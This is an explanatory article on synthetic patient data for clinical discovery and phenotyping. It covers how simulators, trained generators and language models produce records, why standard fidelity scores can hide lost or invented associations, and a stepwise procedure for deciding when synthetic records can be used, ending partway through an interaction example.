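# Synthetic patient data for clinical discovery and phenotyping: how they mislead and how to test them before use

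## What synthetic patient data are, and what discovery and phenotyping need from them

Synthetic patient data are artificial health records that resemble the records of a real population. A record might hold an age, a list of diagnoses, some prescriptions and ten years of blood tests, with no actual person behind it. Researchers have not settled on one definition. Giuffrè and Shung (2023), in *Harnessing the power of synthetic data in healthcare*, discuss one from the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute, which defines synthetic data as data generated by a purpose-built model or algorithm to solve a data science task. Miletic and Sariyar (2025), in *Synthetic data generation methods for longitudinal and time series health data*, a review of 115 studies, instead emphasize resemblance to real datasets. However, a dataset may resemble the real one in most respects and still be useless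 for the task at hand.

Partly synthetic data are real records in which some values, such as those most likely to identify someone, have been replaced with artificial ones. In fully synthetic data, every value is artificial.

### Why hospitals and researchers make them

The most common reason to use synthetic patient data is that health records are confidential and approval to use them takes time. In *What Are the Useful Characteristics of Synthetic Data?*, Frayling, Pattinson and Oliver (2026) interviewed 19 researchers who had worked with secure administrative or health data, 18 of whom had some experience of synthetic versions. The interviewees described trouble finding out what data existed and dealing with the rules for access. They saw synthetic data as useful for planning a study, teaching and collaborating, and none of those uses requires a finding in the synthetic data to be true.

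The Digital Health Discovery Platform reports in *Building a synthetic data network in Canada* that strict privacy rules keep Canadian hospital data in silos. Its pilot will make synthetic lung cancer records from two hospital groups to analyse treatment pathways and patient outcomes. Researchers at Washington University in St. Louis valued synthetic records for speed, and told a webinar that they did not need ethics board approval for each new study that used them, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Washington University Informatics Researchers Describe Value of Synthetic Data*. By September 2025, *Nature* had covered universities' view that such data can bypass the usual ethics review, in a story listed on WashU Medicine's site.

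All of this assumes that synthetic records do not expose the people whose data went into them. The PHG Foundation's *Synthetic health data, real regulatory challenge* reports that regulators by default treat a model trained on personal data, and its output, as personal data until someone demonstrates effective anonymisation. Only 30% of the studies that Miletic and Sariyar reviewed reported any privacy measure.

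Another reason to generate synthetic data is that real data are scarce. SYNTHEMA (2026), a European project on rare blood diseases, spent four years developing ways to generate synthetic patients and to learn from clinical data held at several sites, because no single centre sees many cases. In *Synthetic Data in Healthcare*, a white paper for the European industry association BDVA, Yalic also cites the underrepresentation of some groups in existing data. These uses call for some caution, because a model trained on forty patients with a rare disease can draw only on those forty, however many records it generates.

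### Three ways to make a synthetic patient

A generator is any program or model that produces synthetic records. The most transparent kind is a rule-based simulator. Its designers specify the states a person can pass through (healthy, prediabetic, diabetic and so on) and the probability of moving from one to the next. They take these probabilities from epidemiological statistics. The program then builds a life history by drawing each step at random. Synthea, an open-source tool, is the best-known example. Any association in the output comes from the rules the designers wrote.

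Most recent work instead trains a generator on source data, the real records of some hospital or cohort. Four families of model matter most:

- A generative adversarial network consists of two neural networks, one producing records and the other trying to tell them from source records. Each improves against the other until the forgeries are hard to spot.
- An autoencoder compresses each source record into a short list of numbers and learns to rebuild the record from that list. Feeding it fresh numbers yields new patients.
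- A diffusion model learns to remove noise that its trainers have added to source records in small steps. Starting from pure noise and running those steps gives a new record.
- A transformer treats a patient's history as a sequence of events and learns how probable each next event is, given the earlier ones. It then writes a new history one event at a time.

Trained generators can reproduce associations that nobody explicitly specified, which is why researchers consider using them for discovery. They can also weaken those associations or create ones that are absent from the source data.

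The newest approach has a large language model generate patients from its general knowledge, with no source records. In *Large language models generating synthetic clinical datasets*, Barr, Quan and colleagues (2025) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o for 6,166 surgical patients, describing the 13 columns only in words, and compared the result with real records from a hospital in Seoul. Every value was in a plausible range, and every body mass index (BMI) matched its height and weight. But half the synthetic patients had diabetes, compared with 10% of the real ones, and half received a blood transfusion, compared with 5%. Nearly a fifth were in the surgical risk class for patients whom doctors do not expect to survive without the operation, while none of the real patients were.

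Barr and colleagues then gave the model the real averages, spreads and proportions, and 12 of the 13 columns, including the case number, no longer differed significantly from the real data. The exception was BMI, the only column that depended on the relationship between two others, height and weight. Its mean was 23.6 in the synthetic patients and 23.3 in the real ones. Based on the published figures, drawing heights and weights independently at random would give a mean of about 23.6. The difference is clinically trivial, but it suggests that the model had matched the columns one at a time and lost the tendency of taller people to weigh more, which is the kind of relationship that a search for associations depends on entirely.

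More elaborate systems include checks. *Patient-Zero* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name that generated 60,000 records covering 98 diseases. The system starts from a disease outline, samples the patient's attributes from prevalence figures, and then has a language model write symptoms and examination results. Fixed rules test each stage for impossible anatomy, wrong arithmetic and events out of order, and the system rewrites whatever fails.

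### Fidelity, utility and clinical coherence

Fidelity is how closely the statistics of synthetic data, such as averages, proportions, correlations and changes over time, match those of the source data. If a generator had no source data, its output must be compared with a real population instead, as in the Seoul study. Utility is how well synthetic data serve a stated task in place of real data. It is meaningless without a specific task, so Frayling and colleagues recommend that developers start from clear use cases. They found that existing approaches mostly assess statistical fidelity.

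Clinical coherence is agreement with physiology, medical practice and the order of events, in a single record or across a whole dataset. It varies independently of fidelity. GPT-4o's first set of patients had coherent BMIs but very inaccurate proportions. A dataset could also have exactly the right numbers of men and pregnancies but record some of the pregnancies in men.

### Knowledge discovery and the two kinds of phenotype

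Knowledge discovery means searching data for clinical associations that nobody specified in advance. Lasko, Denny and Levy (2013), in *Computational Phenotype Discovery Using Unsupervised Feature Learning*, contrasted this with ordinary predictive modelling, where an expert picks the outcome and the inputs, so the algorithm finds only the patterns that the expert chose to look for. They trained an algorithm only on uric acid measurements over time from 4,368 people, without any diagnoses. The patterns it learned separated gout from acute leukaemia almost perfectly.

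In this field, a phenotype is a group of patients defined by observable features. Some phenotypes are written as rules, including a widely used one for type 2 diabetes from eMERGE, an American network that links genetic data to medical records. In *Use of diverse electronic medical record systems to identify genetic risk*, Kho, Hayes and colleagues applied this rule across five institutions with different record systems. *Antidiabetic treatment patterns and specialty care utilization* describes a version used by the Cleveland Clinic, in which a patient qualifies with a type 2 diagnosis code plus an abnormal glucose result, such as an HbA1c (a measure of average blood sugar over some months) of 6.5% or more. Four other combinations of codes, drugs and results also count, and a code for type 1 diabetes rules the patient out. *Development and validation of a trans-ancestry polygenic risk score*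 reports that when three eMERGE sites checked the original rule against patients' charts, 98% of the people it labelled diabetic did have the disease, though each site checked at most 100 cases.

Small differences in a rule's wording change which patients it includes. Wandai, Allen and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Type 2 Diabetes Prevalence Estimates*, compared two rules on young adults around Indianapolis. A rule that accepted codes, laboratory results or prescriptions gave a prevalence of 4.1%, and one that relied on diagnosis codes for the final decision gave 2.4%. The two populations overlapped but were not the same, so the wording may not account for the whole gap. The researchers called the estimates equivalent under a preset margin of 2.5 percentage points, which is generous because it exceeds the lower estimate.

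Other phenotypes are clusters that an algorithm finds. The standard example is from sepsis, organ failure caused by an abnormal response to infection. In *Derivation, Validation, and Potential Treatment Implications of Novel Clinical Phenotypes for Sepsis*, Seymour, Kennedy and colleagues (2019) applied consensus k-means clustering to data on 20,189 patients from 12 Pennsylvania hospitals. They used 29 variables from the first six hours of care, including age, vital signs and blood results. The method, which sorts patients into groups with similar values and checks how reliably the same patients end up together, produced four groups.

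| Phenotype | Share of patients | Typical features | Deaths within 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 33% | Least use of drugs to raise blood pressure | 5% |
| Beta | 27% | Older, more chronic illness and kidney dysfunction | 13% |
| Gamma | 27% | More inflammation and lung dysfunction | 24% |
| Delta | 13% | More liver dysfunction and septic shock | 40% |

The algorithm did not use mortality to form the groups, so the spread in mortality between them is some evidence that they are clinically meaningful. The group sizes were also similar in 43,086 later patients from the same hospitals. Evidence from elsewhere is weaker. *Identification and Characterization of Sepsis Phenotypes in an Indian Cohort* also reports four clusters and pairs each with one of Seymour's, but it pairs them by distance, and the gamma pair was more than twice as far apart as the delta pair.

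### An illustrative case

An invented case will serve as the running example. A hospital group trains a generator on the records of 10,000 real people with diabetes. It gives a research team 100,000 synthetic records but keeps the real ones. Each synthetic record contains dated diagnoses, prescriptions and laboratory results, including repeated estimates of how well the kidneys filter blood.

The team wants to know which drugs are associated with kidney failure. This is knowledge discovery, because the team has no particular drug in mind. The team also hopes to find a subgroup whose kidney function declines fast, which would be a phenotype found by clustering. It may later try to turn that cluster into a written rule that a clinic could apply.

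### Why both tasks ask more of data than prediction does

If the team only wanted to predict kidney failure, it would need a model that ranks high-risk patients above low-risk ones. The usual measure is AUROC, the probability that the model gives a higher score to a patient who later has kidney failure than to one who does not. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so many other errors can leave it unchanged.

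Suppose that in the source data drug A is associated with 1.5 times the odds of kidney failure, drug B makes no difference, and nearly everyone who takes one takes both. The generator distorts this slightly, so that in the synthetic records A is associated with twice the odds and B with 0.75 times the odds. A patient on both drugs still has 2 × 0.75 = 1.5 times the odds, so a model fitted to the synthetic records ranks real patients almost as well as one fitted to the source data. But someone using that model for discovery would overestimate the harm of A and wrongly conclude that B protects the kidneys.

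A discovery also needs an accurate estimate of its uncertainty. All the information about kidneys came from 10,000 real people, but ordinary statistical software treats the 100,000 synthetic rows as 100,000 people. It therefore reports standard errors about a third as large as a sample of 10,000 would justify.

Published evaluations rarely cover these matters. In the studies they reviewed, Miletic and Sariyar found a strong emphasis on descriptive statistics and predictive performance, and limited attention to clinical realism or to inferential validity, meaning whether the data preserve the relationships a hypothesis test relies on. A generator with excellent published results may therefore never have been tested for what the diabetes team needs.

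A phenotype must include the right patients. Seymour and colleagues re-ran sepsis trials in simulation, changing only the mix of phenotypes among the enrolled patients. With these changes, early goal-directed therapy went from a more than 33% chance of showing benefit to a more than 60% chance of showing harm. If a synthetic dataset gets the size of a subgroup wrong or puts patients in the wrong subgroup, a trial planned with it could be misleading in the same way.

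Whether a patient belongs to a subgroup can depend on what their record lacks as well as on what it contains. Mayer, Lactaoen and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Phenotype Discovery in Electronic Health Records through Prior Knowledge-Guided Unsupervised Learning*, looked for a subgroup with a particular kind of inflammation among 44,642 adults with asthma. About a quarter had no count of eosinophils, the white blood cells that best mark that inflammation. Who gets the test depends partly on how often a patient sees a doctor, and so perhaps on how ill the patient is. Their model therefore treats a missing result as evidence, and it gives each patient a probability of belonging to the subgroup rather than a yes or no. In the diabetes case, doctors will probably test patients whose kidneys are failing more often than those whose kidneys are stable. A generator that gives every patient a blood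 test once a year would produce records that look better than the real ones but lack one of the signs of a fast decliner.

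## Deciding whether a question can be put to synthetic data

The diabetes team has 100,000 synthetic records and no real ones. Whether the team may use them depends on what it will do with the answer. If a synthetic record crashes a database query, the team loses an afternoon, but a clinic that adopts a wrong definition of fast kidney decline from these records will treat the wrong people.

### Uses in order of what an error costs

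| Use | What an error costs | Evidence to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| Testing code | Time spent debugging | The right columns, formats and codes |
| Teaching | Students remember a wrong figure | Realistic ranges, and a label saying that the patients are artificial |
| Planning a study | The study recruits too few people | Outcome rates and spreads that match real or published figures |
| Training a predictor | Poor predictions | Accuracy on real patients from the place of use, overall and by subgroup |
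| Suggesting hypotheses | Wasted follow-up, and real associations missed | Signs that the generator preserves this type of association, and a way to check results on real records |
| Reporting a finding or fixing a phenotype definition | Wrong treatment, or the wrong patients in a trial | The same analysis on real records, with matching results |

A dataset for testing code needs the right structure and little else. *Innovative digital twin framework for early risk detection and personalized perinatal healthcare* describes pregnancy-monitoring software that its developers tested on 500 simulated women from Synthea to see whether it could combine several streams of data without mixing up patients. They ruled out treating the results as evidence of clinical validity. Momosaki, Ushida and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Evaluation of the Statistical Fidelity of Large Language Model-Generated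 Synthetic Rehabilitation*, suggest that teams waiting for real records can also use synthetic data to write cohort definitions and agree on what each variable means.

Using synthetic data to plan a study is riskier than it looks. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026), an audit of language models that answered questionnaires in place of people, found that the models' answers to different questions correlated more strongly than human answers do. A team that estimated its effect size from such data would overestimate it and recruit too few people to detect the real effect.

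Hypotheses rank above predictors because a predictor can be scored on real patients, while a suggested association goes untested until somebody arranges a test. A search that wrongly finds nothing may do more damage still, since few people follow up a null result. *Should I use Synthetic Data for That?* (Kulynych, Stadler and colleagues, 2026) classes exploratory analysis as a relatively low-stakes use because nobody yet relies on the results. That is true only if the team labels its results as unverified and has somewhere to verify them.

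For uses such as estimating treatment effects, Momosaki and colleagues want investigators to specify their analyses in advance and show that the conclusions agree with held-out real data on the direction, size and uncertainty of each effect, and on performance in subgroups. A team can meet this standard only if it already has access to real data.

### Why more records do not mean more facts

A trained generator can fill in what the source data leave open only with built-in assumptions or chance. *Synthetic Stochastic Time Series from Generative Models* (2026) compares this to enlarging a photograph, which adds pixels but no resolution.

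Dale, Rodu and Baiocchi (2026), in *Synthetic Data, Information, and Prior Knowledge*, give a proof. Let θ be an unknown fact about the population, such as the share of people with diabetes whose kidneys fail. Let X be the source data and S the synthetic data. The probability of obtaining both is

p(X, S | θ) = p(X | θ) × p(S | X)

The generator had access to X and never to θ, so θ does not appear in the second factor. For someone who already has X, adding S therefore reveals nothing more about θ. Dale and colleagues state the result in terms of Fisher information, written I, which measures how precisely a dataset can pin down an unknown quantity. For someone who receives only the synthetic data,

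I_S(θ) ≤ I_X(θ)

however many records S contains. Statisticians already accept this limit for the bootstrap, a method that draws new samples from an existing one. Drawing a million of them does not make the original sample any larger.

Suppose the diabetes team's synthetic data includes 1,000 fast decliners generated from 100 real ones, and 20% of each group took a certain drug. With 100 people, the 95% confidence interval for that share is about 12% to 28%, but software that treats the synthetic patients as 1,000 independent people will report 17.5% to 22.5%. The 20 real patients on the drug might also have shared one doctor who liked prescribing it, in which case the 200 synthetic patients on the drug would reflect that doctor's preference.

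Dale and colleagues conclude that a recipient needs to know how many real patients met the study's inclusion criteria. The team cannot work this out by dividing its 1,000 synthetic fast decliners by ten, because the generator may have changed the proportions. Those 1,000 could derive from 100 real patients or from 40.

The proof applies to a generator that depends on X alone. As *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) points out, many real pipelines also take in outside signals, such as a fixed reference or a program that checks the output. A clinician's rule that deletes records of pregnant men also counts as an outside signal, as does earlier training on another hospital's records, but random noise does not. These signals can improve the data, but anyone who finds in the output that only women become pregnant has rediscovered the clinician's rule. The team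 therefore needs a list of everything that went into the pipeline.

### What a simulator returns

Data from a simulator follow the rules its designers wrote. In Synthea, each disease has a module of rules that developers base on guidelines, articles and databases, as *Generation of a Realistic Synthetic Laryngeal Cancer Cohort for AI Applications* describes.

*SynSUM* (Rabaey, Arno and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of 10,000 artificial primary-care patients. An expert drew the causal links between respiratory diseases, symptoms and treatment for it, and set most of the probabilities. A search of the dataset for the causes of pneumonia can at best recover the expert's diagram. This makes the dataset useful for testing a search method, because the tester knows the right answer.

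Chen, Chun and colleagues (2019), in *The validity of synthetic clinical data*, examined what Synthea's rules produced at the time. For 1.2 million simulated residents of Massachusetts, they calculated four measures that American insurers and hospitals publish as signs of the quality of care.

| Measure | Synthea | Massachusetts | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adults aged 50 to 75 screened for colorectal cancer | 68.7% | 77.3% | 69.8% |
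| Deaths within 30 days of admission for a flare-up of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD) | 0.7% (3 of 409) | 7.0% | 8.0% |
| Complications after hip or knee replacement | 0% (0 of 207) | 2.9% | 2.8% |
| Blood pressure under control after a diagnosis of hypertension | 0% (0 of 241,311) | 74.5% | 69.7% |

The paper is inconsistent about two figures. Its abstract gives 63% for screening. When Chen and colleagues counted every admission of a patient with COPD, the death rate rose to 5.7% according to the text, but the results table gives 4.7%. Neither discrepancy changes the overall pattern.

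Synthea did well on screening, at least against the national rate, because its rules set how often patients receive a service. It did badly on patient outcomes. It recorded no complications after 207 joint replacements, when the real rate would produce about six and the chance of seeing none is well under 1%. Synthea's rules are a likelier explanation than chance, because the measure counts eight complications and Synthea had a directly matching code for only one, pneumonia. Anyone who searched these records for treatments that control blood pressure would have concluded that none work. Chen and colleagues attributed such failures to Synthea not modelling clinicians' departures from guidelines or the outcomes that follow.

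A phenotype rule can also miss patients if it looks for different codes from those in the synthetic data. According to undated slides from WorldVistA, which supports open-source hospital software, Synthea recorded hypertension under a general code that the official blood-pressure measure does not accept. A rule built on the official list would have missed those patients. Chen and colleagues searched for the general code, so this mismatch does not explain their result of zero.

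These results come from an older version of Synthea. Its *Releases* page lists an updated hypertension module, a new sepsis module, and revised costs and demographics. The developers have therefore worked on at least one of the weak areas, but the rates would have to be recalculated to see whether they now match real ones. Some newer datasets are also designed to follow guidelines, so they cannot show where real doctors depart from them. For example, NHS England's *Sample Hypertension Dataset*, a work in progress, simulates the diagnosis and treatment of 1,000 patients according to the national guidelines.

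### What a trained generator returns

*Synthetic data in health care*, a narrative review, describes a comparison of five studies on real data with the same analyses on synthetic data from MDClone, a commercial product. The synthetic estimates were generally close to the real ones, and could be closer when there were many patients for each variable.

That is encouraging, but those researchers could compare their results with those from the real data. Kulynych and colleagues point out that a user normally cannot tell which properties of the source data the synthetic data preserve. The data holder can test particular analyses before release, but if it already knows which analyses the user wants, it could run them on the real records and share the results.

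Privacy adds a stricter limit because, as Kulynych and colleagues explain, an attacker can reconstruct individual records from any release that gives accurate enough answers to too many questions about its source data. A generator can therefore protect patients while guaranteeing accurate answers to a short list of analyses agreed in advance, but not to every possible analysis. Knowledge discovery has no such list, so an association in the diabetes team's data may still be real, but nobody can promise that in advance.

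### What a language model returns

Language models have learned from medical literature, so the patients they generate reflect it. If the diabetes team asked a model for 10,000 patients and found that high blood pressure was associated with kidney failure, the team might have learned only what textbooks already say. An unfamiliar association would be harder to interpret, because it could come from an obscure paper, a stereotype or chance in how the patients were generated.

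The most direct recent test on patient tables is by Momosaki and colleagues. They calculated averages, spreads, ranges and proportions for 12 variables in 1,000 real Japanese patients with hip fractures. In September 2026 they gave these figures to three models, which each wrote 1,000 patients. They asked for clinically plausible relationships between variables but did not supply the real correlations. Gemini's averages were almost exactly right. The correlations were another matter:

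| Pair of variables | Real patients | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of rehabilitation and length of stay | 0.73 | 0.41 | 0.02 | 0.84 |
| Independence at admission and at discharge | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.60 | 0.58 |
| Wait for rehabilitation and wait for surgery | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.42 |

Momosaki and colleagues then predicted each patient's independence at discharge from the other 11 variables. After adjustment for the other variables, the amount of rehabilitation had almost no association with independence in the real patients (a standardised coefficient of 0.007), but the coefficient in Claude's patients was 0.487. A researcher using Claude's patients to look for predictors of recovery would have reported rehabilitation as a strong one, as a textbook might lead them to expect. The study did not test where the models that generated the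 data got their relationships, and each produced only one dataset, so its results cannot be used to rank them. They do show that a false finding can look convincing, because the prediction model fitted to Claude's patients explained 63% of the variation among those patients but did worse than guessing the average every time it was tested on real ones.

Tables with more variables seem harder to synthesize. In *A Case Study Exploring the Current Landscape of Synthetic Medical Record Generation*, Lin, Yu and Lee (2025) used four methods to generate intensive-care records with 83 variables using OpenAI's o1, a model now well out of date. Models trained on these records to predict death had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.62 on real patients, so the worst did no better than chance.

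Inspecting individual patients would not reveal such problems. In *Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations*, Keough (2026) had four inexpensive models answer a depression questionnaire 28,800 times while simulating people of different backgrounds. Of the high-scoring responses, 97% satisfied a formal diagnostic rule. Yet every simulated group that Keough could compare with American survey data scored 2.8 to 5.5 points too high on a 24-point scale. Black adults score slightly higher than White adults in the survey, but two of the models shrank this gap and the other two flattened or reversed it.

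The clearest hint of circularity comes from a trial of ways to encourage vaccination. In *Synthetic Participants for Real Interventions*, Batistoni, Beretta and colleagues (2026) asked language models to predict how participants in Sweden and Ghana had behaved. GPT-4o estimated that a cash payment raised vaccination in Sweden by 4.2 percentage points. This matched the published result, but the effect was 4.7 points in the part of the trial data used for scoring. GPT-4o may have been repeating the published paper, though the gap is small and nobody outside OpenAI can inspect the training data. Before any extra training, three of the four open models predicted that vaccination would rise steeply with income and education, but real participants showed little of this pattern.

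Batistoni and colleagues also trained the open models on a fifth of the data from each trial. In that fifth of the Swedish data, the payment appeared to raise vaccination by 1.6 points, and the models trained on it predicted increases of 1.6 to 2.8 points. They had learned their sample, including its chance variation, as we would expect from the data-processing argument.

Synthetic data is likely to be least reliable for questions about subgroups. *Evaluating the Use of Large Language Models as Synthetic Social Agents* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce 133 known behavioural effects with simulated participants. About 76% of the main effects reappeared, but only 27% of the interactions did. An interaction is an effect that differs between groups or settings, such as a drug harming the kidneys in only one type of patient.

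Giving a model better reference material does not remove the circularity. *Knowledge-Guided Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Zero-Shot Psychiatric Data* (2026) reports that text from diagnostic manuals made synthetic psychiatric questionnaires more realistic. But the system generated each disorder separately, so its data could not show which disorders tend to occur together. An association found in patients generated by a language model is at most a reason to search the literature, where it may already have been reported.

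### When real records are scarce or closed

Synthetic data help more when records are closed to researchers than when they are scarce, because closed records already contain the facts and a good generator can pass some of them on. *Synthetic Health Data* (Susser, Schiff and colleagues, 2024) describes the value of letting researchers explore safely before they test hypotheses on real measurements, and of training people who would otherwise never handle health data. *Addressing the Challenges in Using Synthetic Data for Health Research* (Baschet, Marque and colleagues, 2026) cites one case in which synthetic data cut the set-up time for a cardiovascular data platform from 18 months to one, but cautions that systematic evidence is limited.

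When data are scarce, the missing facts must come from another source. Baschet and colleagues distinguish using synthetic data in place of real records from using it to simulate what nobody has observed, and warn that a dataset suited to one use may not suit the other. Some researchers have proposed adding synthetic patients to clinical trials that recruited too few real ones. Kulynych and colleagues object that ordinary statistical tests aren't guaranteed to be valid on such a mixture, and that the results of a real trial can't be checked against the true effect because nobody knows it.

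Statisticians have methods that correct a model's predictions against real participants and keep the uncertainty estimates valid, but the gains can be modest. In the Swedish trial, Batistoni and colleagues' best result was equivalent to adding about 250 participants to 1,657, and a simple regression on four questionnaire items did nearly as well. Susser and colleagues worry that researchers will synthesise data on hard-to-reach communities instead of recruiting people from them.

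If a question is broad and the answer has to be right, Kulynych and colleagues recommend secure computing environments or restricted access to the real data. In a secure computing environment, approved researchers log in to analyse real records on the data holder's computers, and staff usually check results before releasing them. In federated analysis, researchers send their code to each hospital, which runs it on its own records and returns only summaries or model updates.

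| | Synthetic records | Secure research environment | Federated analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the researcher sees | Artificial patients | Real patients, usually without names | Summaries from each site |
| Open-ended searching | Easy, but every result needs checking | Possible | Awkward, because someone must plan each query |
| Main burden | Verifying results | Approval and checks on outputs | Making the sites' data compatible |

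A secure environment suits the diabetes team best because the team wants to search without a fixed list of questions and one hospital group holds all the records. Federated analysis makes more sense when several hospitals each hold a few cases of a rare disease. Neither removes privacy risk, because released results can still disclose facts about individuals. With either approach, a team can write and debug its code on synthetic records before running it on the real ones.

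### A go or no-go procedure for the diabetes case

1. Write down the question and who will act on the answer. The team wants to know which drugs are associated with kidney failure. If the answer will only guide what it studies next, it can continue. If a clinic will change its prescribing, the answer has to come from real records.
2. Arrange the check on real records before starting. The hospital group could admit the team to a secure environment or run the team's code itself. If it will do neither, this is a no-go, because nobody could tell a true association from a false one.
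3. Find out what went into the generator. This one learned from real records, so the search can continue. With a simulator or a language model it would stop here. The source data must also contain the possible causes. Some painkillers that people buy without a prescription can harm the kidneys, and if the hospitals did not record those purchases, the synthetic records cannot reveal the harm.
4. Ask for the number of real patients behind each comparison. Suppose only six people on a new drug developed kidney failure. Even if the estimate showed no effect, the data would be compatible with anything from less than half the usual risk to more than double. The team should leave that drug out, however many synthetic patients take it.
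5. Ask what the hospital group has tested. Matching averages and a good AUROC are not enough for this question. The team needs evidence about associations between drugs and outcomes, about change in kidney function over time, and about which patients miss their tests.

If the hospital group agrees to the check and its tests are satisfactory, the team can search the synthetic data for drugs, treating the results as hypotheses. It can search for fast decliners on the same terms, provided that the group it finds is based on enough real patients. Turning that group into a written rule for a clinic has to wait until the team has applied the rule to real patients.

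## Reading the standard quality scores

The last item on the diabetes team's list was the hospital group's own test results, which will probably be a page of scores. There is no standard set of scores. *An ELIXIR scoping review on domain-specific evaluation metrics for synthetic data* (Fragkouli, Iqbal and colleagues, 2026) found 156 measures across six fields of the life sciences, 142 of which appeared in only one field. Apart from privacy measures, the measures for health records mostly compare single variables, pairs of variables, whole records or the performance of a prediction model.

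In the formulas below, R is the source data and S is the synthetic data. Many of these measures are distances, which software often subtracts from 1 so that a score of 1 means a perfect match.

### Single variables

For a number such as age, the usual measure is the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic. Let F_R(x) be the share of source patients with a value of x or less, and F_S(x) the same share among synthetic patients. The score is

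1 − max |F_R(x) − F_S(x)|

where the maximum is the widest gap at any value of x. If 40% of real patients and 50% of synthetic ones had a diabetes diagnosis by age 55, and the gap is no wider at any other age, the score is 0.90.

For a category such as smoking status, the usual measure is total variation distance, which the open-source toolkit SDV turns into the score

1 − ½ Σ |R_a − S_a|

R_a and S_a are the shares of real and synthetic patients in category a, and the sum runs over all categories. Large relative errors in rare conditions barely lower this score. If 1% of real patients and 3% of synthetic ones have had a kidney transplant, the generator has tripled the rate, but the score is still 0.98.

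Neither score depends on how variables relate to each other. *One Table, Many Queries* (2026) illustrates this by shuffling each column of a table independently, which preserves each variable's distribution but destroys the associations between variables. The shuffled table would score a perfect 1 on both measures.

### Pairs of variables

For two numerical variables, SDV's *CorrelationSimilarity* page gives the score

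1 − ½ |r_R − r_S|

where r is the correlation in each dataset. The halving keeps the score between 0 and 1, because two correlations can differ by as much as 2, but it also makes large errors look small. GPT-5.6 Sol's hip-fracture patients, whose correlation between rehabilitation and length of stay was 0.41 instead of 0.73, would score 0.84 for that pair, which is "good" on a scale printed in *Generative AI-Based Monte Carlo Simulation for Method Evaluation Using Synthetic Multilevel Data* (2026). A correlation that went from 0.1 to −0.1 would score 0.90, or "excellent", although its direction had reversed. The score also ignores slope, so it cannot show whether kidney function falls by one unit a year or by five.

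For two categorical variables, the contingency score applies total variation distance to the table that crosses them:

1 − ½ Σ |R_ab − S_ab|

where R_ab is the share of source patients in category a of one variable and category b of the other. SDV's *ContingencySimilarity* page warns against comparing Cramér's V instead. Cramér's V measures how strongly two categories are associated, but not in which direction. If a drug went with kidney failure in the source data and with healthy kidneys in the synthetic data, V could be identical in both.

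Software usually averages these scores over all pairs of variables, and most pairs in a health record are only weakly related. With 80 conditions there are 3,160 pairs. Suppose 20 of them have a correlation of 0.5, the rest have none, and the generator reproduces none of those 20 correlations. The average correlation score would still be 0.998.

An average score can just as easily hide false associations. In *OmniSynth*, Zhu, Doremus and colleagues (2026) tested the scores by damaging copies of two health datasets in known ways. When they added a false correlation between one pair of variables, the average correlation score hardly changed. SDV suggests scoring only pairs with a correlation of at least 0.4 in the real data, which stops unrelated pairs from inflating the average. But this also excludes the pairs for which a generator is most likely to have invented an association. Anyone searching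 for associations needs a list of the pairs whose correlations changed most, whatever those correlations were in the real data.

SDV's correlation score also ignores missing values, so a generator that gave every patient a yearly blood test would not score lower for it. Zhu and colleagues built four scores for patterns of missing data. Some responded well to values deleted at random. The score meant to show whether a generator reproduces the reasons values are missing remains untested in practice, because the datasets they used as real data had no missing values.

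### Whole records

The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that synthetic values would have to move to match the real distribution. For one variable, it is the area between the two cumulative curves:

W = ∫ |F_R(x) − F_S(x)| dx

The sliced version extends this to whole records. It scales every variable from 0 to 1, combines each record's variables into a single number using random weights, and calculates W for those numbers. It then repeats this with many other random weights and averages the results. A distance of 0 is perfect. In principle, the sliced distance responds to any difference between the datasets, but a fault confined to three variables out of 80 barely changes it.

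Another approach is to train a classifier to tell real records from synthetic ones and test it on records it has not seen. SDV converts the classifier's AUROC into the score

1 − (2 × AUROC − 1)

and treats any AUROC below 0.5 as 0.5. A classifier that can only guess gives a score of 1, and one with an AUROC of 0.75 gives 0.5. *Accelerating Reproducible Research in Synthetic EHR Generation* (2026) uses accuracy instead, and reads a value near 0.5 as meaning that the synthetic data are indistinguishable from the real data. A related measure, the propensity score mean squared error, is the average of (p − c)², where p is the classifier's estimate that a record is synthetic and c is the actual share of synthetic records.

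These results depend on the classifier. A good score may only mean that the classifier was too simple to detect the difference between real and synthetic records, and a bad score does not show what is wrong with the synthetic data. A bad score could result from a lost association between variables, or merely from nurses having rounded blood pressures to the nearest ten in the real data. Kapar, Koenen and Jullum (2025) therefore examine which variables the classifier relied on, and a data holder could report these too.

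### Train on synthetic, test on real

This test measures utility. An analyst fits one prediction model to synthetic records and another to source records, then scores both on real patients whom neither the models nor the generator has seen. The result is usually the gap

AUROC (trained on real) − AUROC (trained on synthetic)

A gap near zero means the synthetic data preserved whatever the model needed to rank patients by risk of that one outcome. But a model can rank patients well while getting each drug's effect wrong, as the earlier example of drugs A and B showed.

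The test can be meaningless without the model trained on real data. Goncalves, Ray and colleagues (2020), in *Generation and evaluation of synthetic patient data*, trained models on synthetic cancer records and calculated the ratio of their performance on real and synthetic patients. One of their generators drew every variable independently, so its records contained only chance associations, yet it scored a perfect 1.0. A model trained on such records can do little more than predict the most common category, which is correct about equally often in both datasets.

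AUROC also doesn't measure calibration, which is whether a predicted risk of 10% corresponds to 10 events in 100 patients. Kuo, Gallego and Jorm (2026), in *Synthetic but Not Realistic*, trained four generators on a simulated cohort of 50,000 adults. All four reproduced the individual variables, but one produced hazard ratios that were much too large. A model trained on data from another was as well calibrated overall as one trained on the original cohort. But when the cohort was split into fifths by social disadvantage, its calibration slope was off by 0.15 to 0.35 within each fifth, compared with 0.04 to 0.08 for the model trained on the original cohort.

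### An interaction that every pairwise score misses

Suppose half of patients take a drug and half carry a gene variant, independently of each other. In the real data, harm occurs when exactly one of the two is present, while in the synthetic data it occurs in half of patients at random.

| Patients | Share of all patients | Harmed in the real data | Harmed in the synthetic data |
|---|---|---|---|
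| Neither drug nor variant | 25% | 0% | 50% |
| Drug only | 25% | 100% | 50% |
| Variant only | 25% | 100% | 50% |
| Drug and variant | 25% | 0% | 50% |

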